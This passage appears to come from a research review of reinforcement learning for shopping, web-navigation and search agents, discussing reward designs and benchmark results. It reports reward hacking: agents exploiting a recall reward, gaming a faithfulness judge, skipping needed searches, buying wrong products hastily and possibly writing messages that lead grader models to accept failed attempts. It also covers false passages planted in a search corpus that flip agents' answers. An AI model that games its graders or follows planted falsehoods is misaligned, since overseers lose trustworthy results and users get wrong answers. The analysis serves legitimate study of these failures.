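For the sneakers with two required attributes, one colour and a price limit, a purchase in the wrong colour earns 0.75 under the additive rule and 0 under the strict one. A purchase that misses one of the two attributes earns 0.75 under the additive rule and 0.5 under the strict one. The strict rule still gives partial credit when an attribute is missing, but an agent that can find only the wrong colour gains nothing by buying it.

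The team trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, separately for each setting. Some versions were first trained to imitate 6,000 successful attempts by GPT-4.1. The table gives the percentage of tasks with full success.

| Setting | Untrained | Imitation only | Additive reward | Strict reward | Imitation, then strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full request given | 14.1 | 32.5 | 28.1 | 30.2 | 38.9 |
| Full request, with profile | 17.2 | 31.0 | 33.0 | 38.4 | 57.3 |
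| Conversation | 6.5 | 29.3 | 18.6 | 22.3 | 35.5 |
| Conversation, with profile | 13.6 | 30.5 | 28.4 | 28.3 | 34.4 |

The strict reward gave higher success in three settings and made no difference in the fourth, so *ShopSimulator* slightly overstates the result in claiming that it is consistently better. Agents trained on the strict reward also did better on the additive score in all four settings, by 0.8 to 4.3 points. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that question-answering agents trained on exact match beat those trained on F1 even when evaluated by F1. *ShopSimulator* attributes the strict reward's advantage to its focus on whichever requirement the agent handles worst. The agents' better matching of options fits this explanation. The paper did not test the additive reward after imitation, where a developer would most want to know the difference.

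The lengths of the attempts in the conversation setting show both sides of the shortening. Steps here include messages to the customer.

| Agent | Successful attempts | Failed attempts | Attempts ending in a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.7 steps | 22.0 steps | 68.7% |
| Imitation only | 20.5 steps | 32.7 steps | 62.2% |
| Strict reward | 5.9 steps | 8.3 steps | 97.5% |
| Imitation, then strict reward | 6.6 steps | 8.9 steps | 98.1% |

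After reinforcement learning, successful attempts were more common and much shorter, but failed attempts were short too. The final agent was allowed up to 40 steps, and its failures typically ended with the wrong product being bought after about nine. The agent completed more requests than it had under imitation alone, but the share of its purchases that were fully correct fell from 47% (29.3 out of 62.2) to 36% (35.5 out of 98.1). The reward encourages this because a wrong purchase earns at least as much as no purchase, even though the customer may have to return the product. Exact match has the same limit, since a wrong answer earns at least as much as abstaining.

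This did not happen in the setting with a full request and a profile, where reinforcement learning after imitation lowered the share of attempts that ended in a purchase from 97.7% to 83.1% and raised the share of correct purchases from 32% to 69%. Agents that haven't been trained in the shop also often buy too hastily. GPT-5 classified the errors in Claude 4 Sonnet's failed attempts and marked 45.6% of the purchase steps as made without confirming the details and another 31.3% as made after the customer had rejected the product.

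Training with a model as the customer could reinforce habits that real people dislike, so the researchers had human experts play the customer in 20 conversations. The untrained model succeeded in 3, the imitation-trained model in 8 and the model trained with the strict reward in 7. These numbers are very small, but the results suggest that the trained models did not just adapt to the simulated customer.

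### Rewards for matching a recorded action

An agent can also learn to shop from a reward that isn't based on the purchase. *ShoppingBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated shop with 2.5 million products from the Asian retailer Lazada and four types of task. The agent may have to find a single product, find one seller who stocks several products, use a voucher to stay within a budget, or work out a fact before it can find the product. In one task of the last type, the customer wants a basketball jersey from a university but identifies the university only by an engineer who once taught there. A task counts as a success only if every condition is met.

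The training reward instead depends on how closely each tool call matches GPT-4.1's. The researchers first had GPT-4.1 attempt the training tasks and kept only the fully successful attempts, about half. They trained a 4B Qwen3 model to imitate these, then trained it further with GRPO. Each tool call earns from −3 to 3 for how well its tool name, input names and input values match GPT-4.1's, plus 1 for correct format.

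| Task type | Untrained | Imitation | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a product | 36.4% | 55.6% | 60.8% |
| Work out a fact first | 18.7% | 52.7% | 46.7% |
| Several products, one seller | 8.8% | 39.2% | 53.2% |
| Voucher and budget | 8.4% | 30.4% | 33.2% |
| Average | 18.0% | 43.6% | 48.7% |

The final average slightly exceeds GPT-4.1's 48.2%, and most of the gain came from imitation. The 14-point rise on tasks that ask for several products from one seller is too large to be chance on 250 tasks. The fall on tasks that require looking up a fact is 9 tasks out of 150. This could be chance, or it could be an effect of the matching rule, which gives a differently worded web search that finds the same fact a lower reward than a copy of GPT-4.1's query.

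Matching gives a reward at every step, and an agent can't earn it by exploiting a loose check on the purchase. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the agent's own sequence of actions works, so the agent can't learn from it how to recover from mistakes that GPT-4.1 never made. *WorkForceAgent-R1* (2025) uses a similar rule for tasks in web-based business software. An action earns 1 if both its type and its details are correct, and 0.1 if only the type is. Correct format adds another 0.1.

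*Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict whether a human shopper will next click something, type a search or leave the site, and what they will click or type. Matching the shopper's action is therefore the goal itself. Leaving is the easiest action to predict correctly because it has no details to get right. To stop the model from always predicting it, *Shop-R1* gives extra reward for the details of the other two actions and multiplies the reward for a correct button name or search text by 1,000.

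Without that multiplier, the share of exactly correct predictions by the 3B model hardly changed (27.8% against 27.7%), but a measure that weights the three types of action equally fell from 31.3% to 11.7%, because the model had drifted towards predicting that the shopper would leave. The multiplier reduced this problem but did not remove it. About four fifths of the improvement over imitation still came from predicting departures better. Accuracy on departures rose from 49.8% to 81.8%, while accuracy on clicks rose only from 4.9% to 7.4%. A 0.5B model trained with the full reward matched the 3B model's overall accuracy by predicting departures almost perfectly (97.1%) and getting very little else right.

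### Websites where a rule or a model judges the result

Work on web agents began with much smaller tasks. MiniWoB, from 2017, trains agents to operate simple web pages with individual mouse clicks and keystrokes. Researchers trained agents on it in several ways. *Learning to Navigate the Web* (2018), for example, used gradually harder tasks. Yao and colleagues criticised MiniWoB for not requiring long sequences of decisions across different pages, whereas WebShop and the later WebArena do require them.

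On WebArena's working copies of websites, the reward is usually 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, but methods differ in how they judge completion. WebRL, a 2024 system that later studies use as a baseline, generates new training tasks. According to *AutoGLM* (2024), it writes easier and harder variants of tasks the agent failed, then filters them for the next round of training. Nobody has written a check for these new tasks, so WebRL trains a model to judge whether an attempt succeeded. This allows an unlimited supply of tasks, but the model's grading errors produce wrong rewards.

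*WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) takes its rewards from WebArena's built-in rules. The agents first learned to imitate recorded attempts, then trained with a version of GRPO on 647 WebArena tasks. They were tested on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite.

| Agent | Success rate on WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, untrained on these sites | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 8.5% |
| The same, imitation | 20.6% |
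| The same, WebRL (learned grader) | 42.4% |
| The same, WebAgent-R1 (rules) | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 6.1% |
| The same, imitation | 20.0% |
| The same, WebAgent-R1 (rules) | 33.9% |

Both forms of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate the 8B model had reached through imitation. Their results differ by about four tasks, and the systems also collect and reuse attempts differently, so the gap is not evidence that rules are better than a learned grader. Results varied by site. The 3B agent's success rate rose from 16.7% to 53.3% on the code-hosting site but fell from 42.1% to 26.3% on the forum, probably a drop of three tasks out of 19.

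The agent took increasingly many actions early in training, then fewer while the reward stayed roughly level. Wei and colleagues reasonably call the later drop efficiency. But the same rules determine both the training reward and the test result, so the success rate would also have risen if the agent had learned to satisfy a rule without completing the task.

The test tasks also come from the same websites as the training tasks, and *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) notes that WebArena contains many similar tasks. The results measure how well agents learn to use these sites more than how well they use the web in general. They also depend on the choice of tasks. In *DynaWeb* (2026), a Llama 3.1 8B agent trained with WebRL succeeded on only 26.7% of tasks on WebArena's self-hosted sites.

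Systems from 2026 use both approaches and combine them. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) includes the full instructions for a learned grader, which receives the user's request, the list of the agent's actions and the final page, and must answer yes or no. A grader with only this information can't verify a price that the agent read on an earlier page, and it can detect unwanted changes on other pages only if the action list reveals them. *OpAgent* (2026) trains on WebArena with a hybrid reward and then adds high-reward attempts to the data for imitation. If the reward wrongly accepts an attempt, the agent learns from that error through both the reward and imitation.

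Live websites have no stored database for a rule to check, and they change from day to day. *From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks* (2026) says that methods such as GRPO, which need fresh attempts for every update, are hard to apply there, and it uses GRPO only in WebShop. *OpenWebRL* (2026) shows that such training can work on live websites. Its reward combines a model's judgement of success with a score for correct format. The average success rate of its 4B agent on three live-web benchmarks rose from 39.3% to 52.0% with imitation and to 68.4% with reinforcement learning. An 8B agent, twice the size, ended only 0.3 percentage points higher, at 68.7%.

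A 16-point gain from reinforcement learning is large, but how much of it users would notice depends on the graders' accuracy, since models that judge web tasks often accept failed attempts. An agent trained against one such judge may have learned to write closing messages that lead other judges to accept failed attempts too. Human reviewers could check whether the share of false acceptances had grown by examining a sample of accepted attempts from before and after training.

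### Collapse in multi-step training

Training over many steps can also break down. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small models on WebShop and three simple games: choosing between two gambles, pushing boxes onto targets, and crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes. In the games, the reward rose at first and then often collapsed. The models reasoned about each situation in varied ways early in training, but later repeated the same phrases and choices whatever the situation, a pattern the researchers call the "Echo Trap".

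The average reward usually fell only after other signs of trouble had appeared. In one frozen-lake run, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task dropped sharply at step 40, when performance was near its best, but the average reward didn't collapse until around step 90. Runs rarely recovered after the size of the updates suddenly spiked. This is training collapse rather than reward hacking, although it seems to have started with a habit that earned reward early on.

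RAGEN's remedy is to rank tasks by how much rewards vary across repeated attempts and train only on the most variable ones, similar to how *DAPO* removes groups with identical results. In the frozen-lake game with PPO, keeping the top 75% of tasks delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top half prevented it. The benefit was smaller with GRPO.

On WebShop, training improved steadily with both algorithms. The researchers suggest that the model's prior knowledge of language and shopping let it earn a good reward from the start. Model size could also explain the steady improvement, since the WebShop model had 3 billion parameters and the models for the games had only half a billion. RAGEN is therefore good evidence that multi-step training can collapse, but weak evidence that shopping agents are prone to this.

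When the reward depended only on completing the task, the reasoning that models wrote before each action sometimes misdescribed the state of the game. In other cases, the models began choosing actions without reasoning first.

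## What agents do on the way to a correct answer

An outcome reward is the same for an agent that finds the correct answer in a passage and one that repeats its queries, ignores the results and answers correctly from memory. Several groups have read search agents' trajectories to find out how common the latter behaviour is. Much of their evidence comes from Search-R1 agents or agents trained in nearly the same way.

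### Skipped, repeated and malformed searches

Wang and colleagues, who defined the recall reward described earlier, trained 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and an exact-match (EM) reward. They then tested the agents on seven question sets and counted an attempt as flawed if the agent never searched, repeated a query, or made an invalid search, such as one with a broken marker or a blank query. Of the 3B agent's attempts, 23.4% were flawed.

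| | 3B, flawed | 3B, clean | 7B, flawed | 7B, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text contains the answer | 43.2% | 64.5% | 37.4% | 67.9% |
| Final answer right (EM) | 19.8% | 52.0% | 17.4% | 56.9% |

Part of the difference in retrieval is unavoidable, because an agent that never searches retrieves nothing. The 3B accuracy figures are also inconsistent. With 23.4% of attempts flawed, overall accuracy should be 44.5%, but Wang and colleagues report 36.0% for what appears to be the same agent. The retrieval figures do match its reported average of 59.5%. If the 19.8% accuracy for flawed attempts and the 36.0% overall are both correct, clean attempts were right about 41% of the time, and the gap is 21 points instead of 32.

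Even a gap of that size doesn't show that the flaws cause wrong answers, since hard questions can lead to both flawed searches and wrong answers. An agent whose first query finds nothing useful has more reason to search again, and each further search is another chance to repeat a query or break a marker. Suppose that half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that an agent gets 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right whether or not its searches are flawed. If 10% of its attempts at easy questions and 60% of its attempts at hard questions are flawed, it will be right in 17% of flawed attempts and 45% of clean ones. That gap is nearly as large as the published one, even though the flaws in this example have no effect on accuracy.

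Skipped searches could bias the comparison the other way, because an agent may skip the search when it already knows the answer. Wang and colleagues compared attempts pooled across all questions. Comparing flawed and clean attempts at the same question would remove most of the problem, and GRPO produces several attempts at each question throughout training.

When the agent failed to retrieve the answer, its queries were usually valid and distinct. Of these failed attempts, 33.3% were flawed in this sense with the 3B model and 19.6% with the 7B model.

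### Training the search before the answer

Wang and colleagues addressed this problem by training the agent in two stages, first with only the recall reward, which is a string match on the retrieved text, and then with only the EM reward. The table shows the results for the 3B model.

| | Flawed attempts | Answer retrieved | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM only | 23.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% |
| After the recall stage | 14.6% | 62.6% | 29.2% |
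| After both stages | 7.0% | 64.5% | 40.3% |

Nearly half of the fall in flawed attempts came in the second stage, when the agent received no reward for its searches. This complicates Wang and colleagues' conclusion that an EM reward fails to improve searching. The same reward left many flaws when training started from the untrained model, but it removed flaws when the agent had already practised searching.

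They also tried subtracting 0.2 from the first-stage reward for any attempt with a flawed search. After that stage, 5.1% of attempts had a flawed search, compared with 14.6% without the penalty. But the final agent was slightly worse, with an average EM over the seven sets of 0.347, compared with 0.363 without the penalty. If flawed searches were a main cause of wrong answers, removing more of them should have helped. The result fits better with many of them being symptoms of a hard question, though a difference of 0.016 could also be chance.

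When the first stage ran for longer than about 50 steps, recall kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped abruptly. Wang and colleagues describe this as the model exploiting the recall reward. A simpler explanation is that the recall reward doesn't depend on the answer, so nothing in that stage preserved the agent's ability to answer. The team therefore switched to the second stage just before the drop. Agents that were switched after 100 or 200 steps needed much more training to recover.

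### Whether the agent's reasoning uses what it found

An agent can search cleanly and still ignore the results. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested for this by dividing each trajectory into reasoning, queries, retrieved text and the answer, and checking three links between them:

- Retrieved text to reasoning: the reasoning after a search should be a valid summary of, or deduction from, the text just retrieved.
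- Reasoning to query: a query should follow from a gap in knowledge that the preceding reasoning identifies or implies.
- Reasoning to answer: the last piece of reasoning should support the final answer.

They called a link faithful if it passed its check. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two links, and a program checked the third by searching for the answer's text in the last piece of reasoning. The table shows the share of links that passed on HotpotQA. ReSearch is another agent trained on an outcome reward, and the two-stage agents are from Wang and colleagues.

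| Agent | EM | Text to reasoning | Reasoning to query | Reasoning to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7B | 0.433 | 56.4% | 81.7% | 77.4% |
| Search-R1, 7B, with format bonus | 0.436 | 23.6% | 82.7% | 12.2% |
| ReSearch, 7B | 0.406 | 58.6% | 80.8% | 91.2% |
| Two-stage agent, 7B | 0.424 | 16.0% | 25.6% | 48.5% |
| Two-stage agent, 3B | 0.352 | 8.1% | 36.1% | 68.8% |

Wang and colleagues counted few flawed searches by the 3B two-stage agent, but its reasoning reflected the retrieved text only 8% of the time. Counting malformed and repeated queries doesn't show whether the agent wrote anything about what it found.

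The second row is the most informative because it isolates a change of reward. Jin and colleagues trained both Search-R1 agents from the same base model with PPO, but added a bonus for correct format to the reward of only one. On Natural Questions, the first measure was 68.5% without the bonus and 24.1% with it, and the third fell from 80.8% to 3.2%, while EM rose by 0.008. Someone comparing the agents by EM alone would have concluded that the bonus made little difference.

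Zhou and colleagues read the second agent's trajectories and found that after a search it often wrote only that it needed to find something out, then sent the next query. It tended to continue like this until it reached the search limit and had to answer. A model can use text in its context without writing about it, so the low scores don't mean that the agent ignored the passages. It was almost certainly reading them, though it no longer left a written account that a person could check, because its average EM was far above that of the same-sized agent that Jin and colleagues trained with random passages.

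The judge's instructions were also looser than the definition, requiring only that the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information, so reasoning that discusses a passage but misreads it could pass. The 56% for Search-R1 may thus be too high for sound use of evidence, though too low for any use at all. One of the researchers labelled 100 examples by hand, and the judge agreed on 87 of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.739. With that error rate, the gap between Search-R1 and ReSearch is too small to be meaningful, but the drop caused by the format bonus is far too large to come from judging errors.

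### Rewarding faithful reasoning

Zhou and colleagues then trained the 7B base model with a faithfulness reward, weighted at 0.05, added to EM. Calling Claude to judge every step would have cost too much, so they trained a 14B model to imitate its judgements and used that model's scores. They added the faithfulness reward only after the first pass through the training data. Averaged over seven question sets, the share of reasoning that reflected the retrieved text rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and EM rose from 0.431 to 0.447. Three repeat runs gave EM averages of 0.442, 0.446 and 0.445, so the gain in accuracy is small but probably real.

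The gain in faithfulness is less certain because the researchers measured it with the same 14B model that supplied the reward. The agent may have learned to write text that this model scores too highly.

They conclude that more faithful reasoning leads to better answers, but the results for individual question sets don't fit this well. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, EM rose by 0.042, the largest gain, while faithfulness rose only from 34.9% to 35.4%. On Natural Questions, faithfulness rose from 76.2% to 93.3%, but EM rose by only 0.004. Something else about the extra reward may have helped, perhaps the denser training signal.

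Adding the faithfulness reward from the first step raised faithfulness further, to 76.6%, and left EM at 0.433. Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking. It might equally be a trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy, both of which the designers wanted. To tell which it is, people would have to check whether the additional reasoning scored as faithful was sound.

### Searches the agent could have skipped

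Some agents search when they could give the same answer without searching. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, measured this in the 7B Search-R1 agent and a similar agent, R1-Searcher, on four sets of questions that need several facts. For each search, they cut off the agent's record just before it wrote the query, added an instruction to answer from its own knowledge, and let it continue without searching. If this answer matched the one it had reached with the search, they counted the search as avoidable. By this test, 27.7% of Search-R1's searches and 20.2% of R1-Searcher's were avoidable.

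The main text describes avoidable searches as cases where the agent could have answered correctly without searching. But the procedure in the appendix checks only whether the two answers were equivalent, so a search also counts as avoidable if the agent would have been wrong either way. The test also relies on hindsight. An agent that is 60% sure of a fact has good reason to look it up, even if the search then confirms what it thought.

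Wu and colleagues compared the statements that Search-R1 and R1-Searcher made in steps without a search against answers from GPT-4o. They found that 34% of Search-R1's statements and 63% of R1-Searcher's did not match. If GPT-4o was mostly right, the agents often failed to search when they should have. Exact-match training discourages abstention, so they had little reason to admit ignorance instead.

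The number of searches follows the same pattern as the flaws that Wang and colleagues counted. Each MuSiQue question has a known number of steps, and Search-R1 ran more searches than there were steps on 51% of questions. It answered 17% of these correctly, compared with 31% of the questions where the number of searches matched the number of steps. The extra searches are unlikely to have caused most of the wrong answers, because an agent that hasn't found what it needs keeps searching.

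Wu and colleagues also tried rewarding a correct answer only if the model had given every token in its queries a probability above 0.4. In a 3B agent, this lowered the share of non-search steps containing an error from 42.0% to 34.7%, and average exact match rose from 0.309 to 0.344. The share of avoidable searches fell only slightly, from 21.1% to 19.9%.

### What the reward changed

The inspections so far looked at agents after training. Without the same measurements on the untrained model, they can't show that the reward caused a behaviour, because the model may have behaved that way from the start. This was largely true of the repeated documents in Zhao and colleagues' IGPO runs. Even with an untrained baseline, any reinforcement learning might have had the same effect. Attributing a behaviour to exact match therefore also requires a second agent that differs only in its reward, as in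 the comparison with and without the format bonus.

*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a before-and-after comparison because it tracked an agent's searches throughout training with an outcome reward. Early on, the agent answered some questions without searching, but by step 50 it searched on nearly every question. The share of searches made after it already had enough evidence kept rising and approached 50%, likely because an outcome reward does not penalize extra searches and they sometimes help.

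Outcome rewards don't always encourage searching. Jin and colleagues' agent whose searches returned random passages soon stopped searching, because searching never helped it. The agents that Wang and colleagues trained with exact match also made some attempts without searching. How the reward affects searching depends on how often a search changes the answer during training, which in turn depends on the search engine, the questions and what the model already knows.

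A search that is necessary early in training may also become unnecessary later. Tang and colleagues found that the share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

### Penalising only unnecessary searches

Tang and colleagues tried to reduce needless searching by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each search. The number of searches fell sharply, but accuracy dropped below that of ordinary training, and training collapsed at around step 250. They call this reward hacking, arguing that the agent avoided searches it needed. They report accuracy and search counts but not the total reward, so it isn't clear whether the agent was earning more reward by skipping searches or simply failing.

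Their own method sets the price separately for each question. The current model makes one group of attempts with the search engine switched off and another with it on. The results decide which rule applies:

| Result of the two groups | Penalty on a correct attempt |
|---|---|
| At least two right answers without searching | α for every search |
| No right answers without searching, some with it | α for each search beyond the fewest that sufficed in any correct attempt |
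| Anything else | None |

Here α is a small constant. The penalties apply only when the answer is fully correct, so the agent gains from searching less only if its answer is still right. The researchers switch the penalties on only once accuracy has stopped improving. Without that delay, the 3B agent's accuracy was 40.9% instead of 45.8%.

| 7B agent | Accuracy | Searches per question | Searched though it could answer from memory | Redundant searches |
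|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 82.8% | 18.9% |
| Tang and colleagues' agent | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% | 6.3% |

An LLM judge graded the answers in this comparison. The higher accuracy probably doesn't come from the penalties. In the 3B training run, the average number of searches fell from about 2 to below 1 when the penalties took effect, while F1 dipped slightly and then held steady. The agent seems to have stopped making many unnecessary searches, with little loss of accuracy.

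Lucky guesses can make the method penalize searches that were needed. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses at random gets at least two of five answers right 81% of the time, and the rule would then penalize every search. Likewise, if one attempt guesses correctly after a single search, a careful attempt that used two searches to establish the answer is penalized. Tang and colleagues' definition of an unnecessary search also assumes that only correctness matters. A user who wants to see a source is worse off when the agent answers from memory, even if the answer is correct.

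### Shortcuts in the training questions

How much an agent must search to earn its reward depends on the questions. A question that appears to need four facts may contain one clue that is enough to identify the answer. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways a question can need less searching than it appears to: one page may support several clues, a single clue may fit only one candidate, exact names or numbers in the question may work directly as queries, or the model may recognise the answer from memory.

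One of their examples asks for the director of a film. Among other clues, the draft question mentioned an aircraft that left an institution with four runways and that the Soviet Union shot down in the year the film was released. Those two details identified the incident, and therefore the year. The revised question mentions only an international airport and a country that shot down an aircraft during the Cold War.

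Deng and colleagues look for shortcuts from memory by checking whether the model names the right answer before that answer appears in any retrieved text. They ran Qwen3.5-397B on 200 questions from each of several training sets and applied this test to the successful attempts. The table shows three existing sets and their own, FORT.

| Training set | Answer named before it was found | Questions solved | Round in which the answer first appears | Searches and page visits per solved question |
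|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek | 2.1% | 97.5% | 5.7 | 20.6 |
| FORT | 10.7% | 60.5% | 46.9 | 141.0 |
| DeepResearch-9K | 27.3% | 49.5% | 3.4 | 47.8 |
| OpenSeeker | 31.9% | 67.5% | 9.3 | 84.7 |

On OpenSeeker, nearly a third of the successful attempts named the answer first, even though they used about 85 retrieval calls on average. Long searches are therefore poor evidence that a question requires searching. The agent may have the answer early and spend the remaining calls on checks or detours. Deng and colleagues cite *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, August 2026) for the related conclusion that the length of a search doesn't show when an agent found useful evidence or whether it used that evidence well.

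Naming an answer early can be sensible research if the agent then looks for proof. The test doesn't distinguish this from a guess the agent never checks. It also leaves out wrong guesses, since it covers only successful attempts.

Shortcuts seem to make questions worse for training. Deng and colleagues made two training sets, one from existing questions and one from FORT, each with 3,000 trajectories that averaged 100 retrieval calls. The answer came first in 16.1% of the trajectories in the existing set and 9.2% in the FORT set. Agents trained on the existing set scored 60.7% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, and those trained on the FORT set scored 63.9%. These agents learned by imitating a stronger model, so the result doesn't measure the effect of training with a reward on the same questions. In reinforcement learning, an attempt that takes the shortcut would earn full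 reward.

*Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined practice questions that one model had written for another. The questions came from a reproduction of an earlier system, Dr. Zero, in which the question writer starts from one passage and can search for more. The writer's reward depends on how difficult the question is for the answering model. About 20,000 of the questions were labelled as needing two or more steps. With a 3B Qwen2.5 model, the writer produced all but one of these without searching, and 96.4% of the answers were already in the starting passage. With a newer 4B model, it produced 84.7% without searching, and 83.9% of the answers were in the starting passage.

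The reward made no distinction between a question that is hard because it combines several passages and one that is hard for some other reason. Qian and colleagues replaced it with a direct test of whether the evidence is needed. They give the question writer a chain of linked facts, with a passage for each. A separate, frozen model then computes how probable the intended answer is under different amounts of evidence, and the main part of the reward depends on

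$$g = \ell(\text{all passages}) - \max_{b}\,\ell(b)$$

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the answer, and b ranges over the shortcuts: no passage at all, the starting passage alone, the results of one search, or any single passage in the chain. The question earns this reward only if g is above zero, meaning that the full evidence makes the answer more probable than every shortcut does.

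A judge model then tried to answer 100 questions from each system using each shortcut. The system in the middle column uses the same chains of facts as the one in the last column but keeps the difficulty reward.

| Enough to answer the question | Dr. Zero | Fact chains, difficulty reward | Fact chains, evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 17% | 48% | 5% |
| Starting passage alone | 81% | 20% | 3% |
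| One search | 65% | 45% | 2% |
| Any single passage | 88% | 51% | 5% |

The low figures in the last column are partly expected, since the reward targets exactly these four shortcuts. The results of agents trained on the questions are more independent evidence. A 3B agent averaged 0.375 EM on seven question sets when its training questions were produced with the evidence reward, and 0.343 with the difficulty reward. On MuSiQue, whose questions were built to require several steps, the scores were 0.172 and 0.121. Both agents were themselves rewarded only for correct answers, so better questions improved their results without any change to that reward.

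### When an agent needs the evidence

How often search agents get right answers without using what they find depends on the questions, as accuracy figures from Tang and colleagues show. On PopQA, a set of single-fact questions, an untrained 7B model with no search engine was right 16.9% of the time and the Search-R1 agent 44.9%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 55.7% and 68.3%. Training may have raised the agent's scores in other ways too, but searching probably accounts for much of the larger gap on PopQA.

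The difference is probably due to how well known the answers are. On TriviaQA, an agent could ignore every passage and still be right more than half the time. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps, the untrained model was right only 8.8% of the time. Zhao and colleagues' agent probably also got many questions with missing evidence right because the answers were well known. When the answer is obscure and there are many possibilities, an agent can't rely on memory or guessing and has to find the evidence to be right.

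OpenSeeker's 31.9% is compatible with this. That test also counts an agent that names the right answer ten searches before finding support for it, and a strong model will recognise some answers even in a set designed to be hard.

How strongly exact match pushes an agent to search therefore depends on the training questions. The most common recipe trains on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and on both, the untrained 7B model was right about 28% of the time without searching. A developer can measure this before training by running the model with the search engine switched off, then remove the questions it already answers correctly. The developer would need to repeat the check during training, because the share of questions that Tang and colleagues' agent could answer from memory nearly doubled within 200 steps.

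## Tests that change the evidence or the request

In an ordinary training corpus, the first passage that states an answer is usually right, so an agent can earn a high reward by trusting it. Test questions that use the same corpus don't show whether the agent would notice a wrong passage. To test this, researchers change what the agent's search engine can find, or what the user asks for, without retraining the agent.

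### False copies beside the true source

In *EchoSpec*, Yang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind. They took 1,114 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, each with a known source passage stating the answer. For each question, a language model wrote short passages asserting a plausible false answer without support. The researchers added one, three or eight of these to the usual 2018 copy of Wikipedia and kept the true source passage. As a control, they added the same passages with the true answer swapped in. Because the wording was otherwise identical, an agent could not recognise a false copy by its style.

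One question asks what year the man who employed William Flannery as an architect entered publishing. The man was William Randolph Hearst, and his Wikipedia article gives 1887, but the added passages gave 1890. Search-R1 searched for Flannery, got only added passages in its three results, and answered 1890 without looking up Hearst.

The main measure is how often an agent switched to the false answer on questions it had answered correctly with the unchanged corpus. A single false copy overturned 29% to 48% of correct answers in the first set of agents tested. With eight copies, the share was 58% to 73% across five untrained models and seven released search agents. Larger models did no better, with the untrained 7B model switching on 61% and the 32B model on 63%.

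These percentages describe a minority of the questions, since Search-R1 initially answered only 26% correctly and the untrained 7B model about 18%. The effect is clearer in accuracy over all the questions, which for the first set of agents was 17–26% on the unchanged corpus, 5–9% with eight false copies and 48–57% with eight true ones. The agents' answers mostly followed the copies, whether they were true or false.

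### How much of this came from training

Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes agents more likely to follow false copies, but their evidence is weak. With eight copies, Search-R1 switched away from 66% of its correct answers, four to five points more than the 7B model it started from. These percentages are based on roughly 290 and 200 answers, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. In another of their tables, the gap is 10 points.

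They also trained three models themselves with an exact-match (EM) reward, and the results point both ways:

| Switched to the false answer, eight copies | Before training | After EM training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.5% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 66.7% |

With only one false copy, the 7B model switched less often after training (35.2%) than before (41.9%). With eight false copies, its accuracy on all questions rose from 5.5% to 8.1% after EM training, a small improvement that the switching rate does not show. The trained model lost a larger share of its correct answers, but it had more of them to begin with. Most of the weakness was therefore present before training. EM training did not remove it and may have made it somewhat worse in the Qwen models.

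### Stopping before the source

Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question on the unchanged corpus, 1.89 with eight false copies and 1.91 with eight true ones. It seems to have stopped searching once a passage stated an answer. Most attempts that ended this way never reached the source. The next table covers the questions that each 7B model had answered correctly on the unchanged corpus.

| | Untrained | EM-trained |
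|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the true source, one false copy | 52.6% | 72.0% |
| Retrieved the true source, eight false copies | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| Switched, eight copies, source retrieved | 30.8% | 33.7% |
| Switched, eight copies, source not retrieved | 69.7% | 81.9% |

About five in six of the EM-trained agent's switches came from attempts that never retrieved the source. Yang and colleagues infer from this that agents weigh evidence well once they have it. That is generous, since about a third of the attempts that retrieved the source still ended in a switch. The comparison may also overstate how much retrieval helps, because the source is more likely to turn up on questions that are easier to search for.

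Raising the limit from four searches to eight did not help. With eight false copies present, Search-R1 still stopped after about two searches. The researchers then forced it to search at least three times and hid passages it had already seen. This raised the share of attempts that reached the source from 14.0% to 29.5%, but the agent still changed 55.5% of its correct answers, down from 64.4% when it could stop early.

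One reason is that agents often search next for the false answer itself. For a question about who wrote the song "The Story", the added passages named Tim Hanseroth instead of his twin brother Phil. Search-R1 used "Tim Hanseroth" as its second query, found that he did write songs for the singer, Brandi Carlile, and took this as confirmation.

Other research agents have similar trouble. *DRNOISE* (2026) keeps the task, the true records and the search tools the same but adds one document that directly states a conflicting answer. Agents did not consistently find the detailed records, reconcile them with the document and act on them. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested two open-source research systems, each with three language models, and one commercial system. Defences applied before and after the research reduced the number of false conclusions the agents adopted, but did not eliminate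 them. Neither result isolates the effect of a training reward, but both suggest that better retrieval alone would not solve the problem.

### Training an agent to look further

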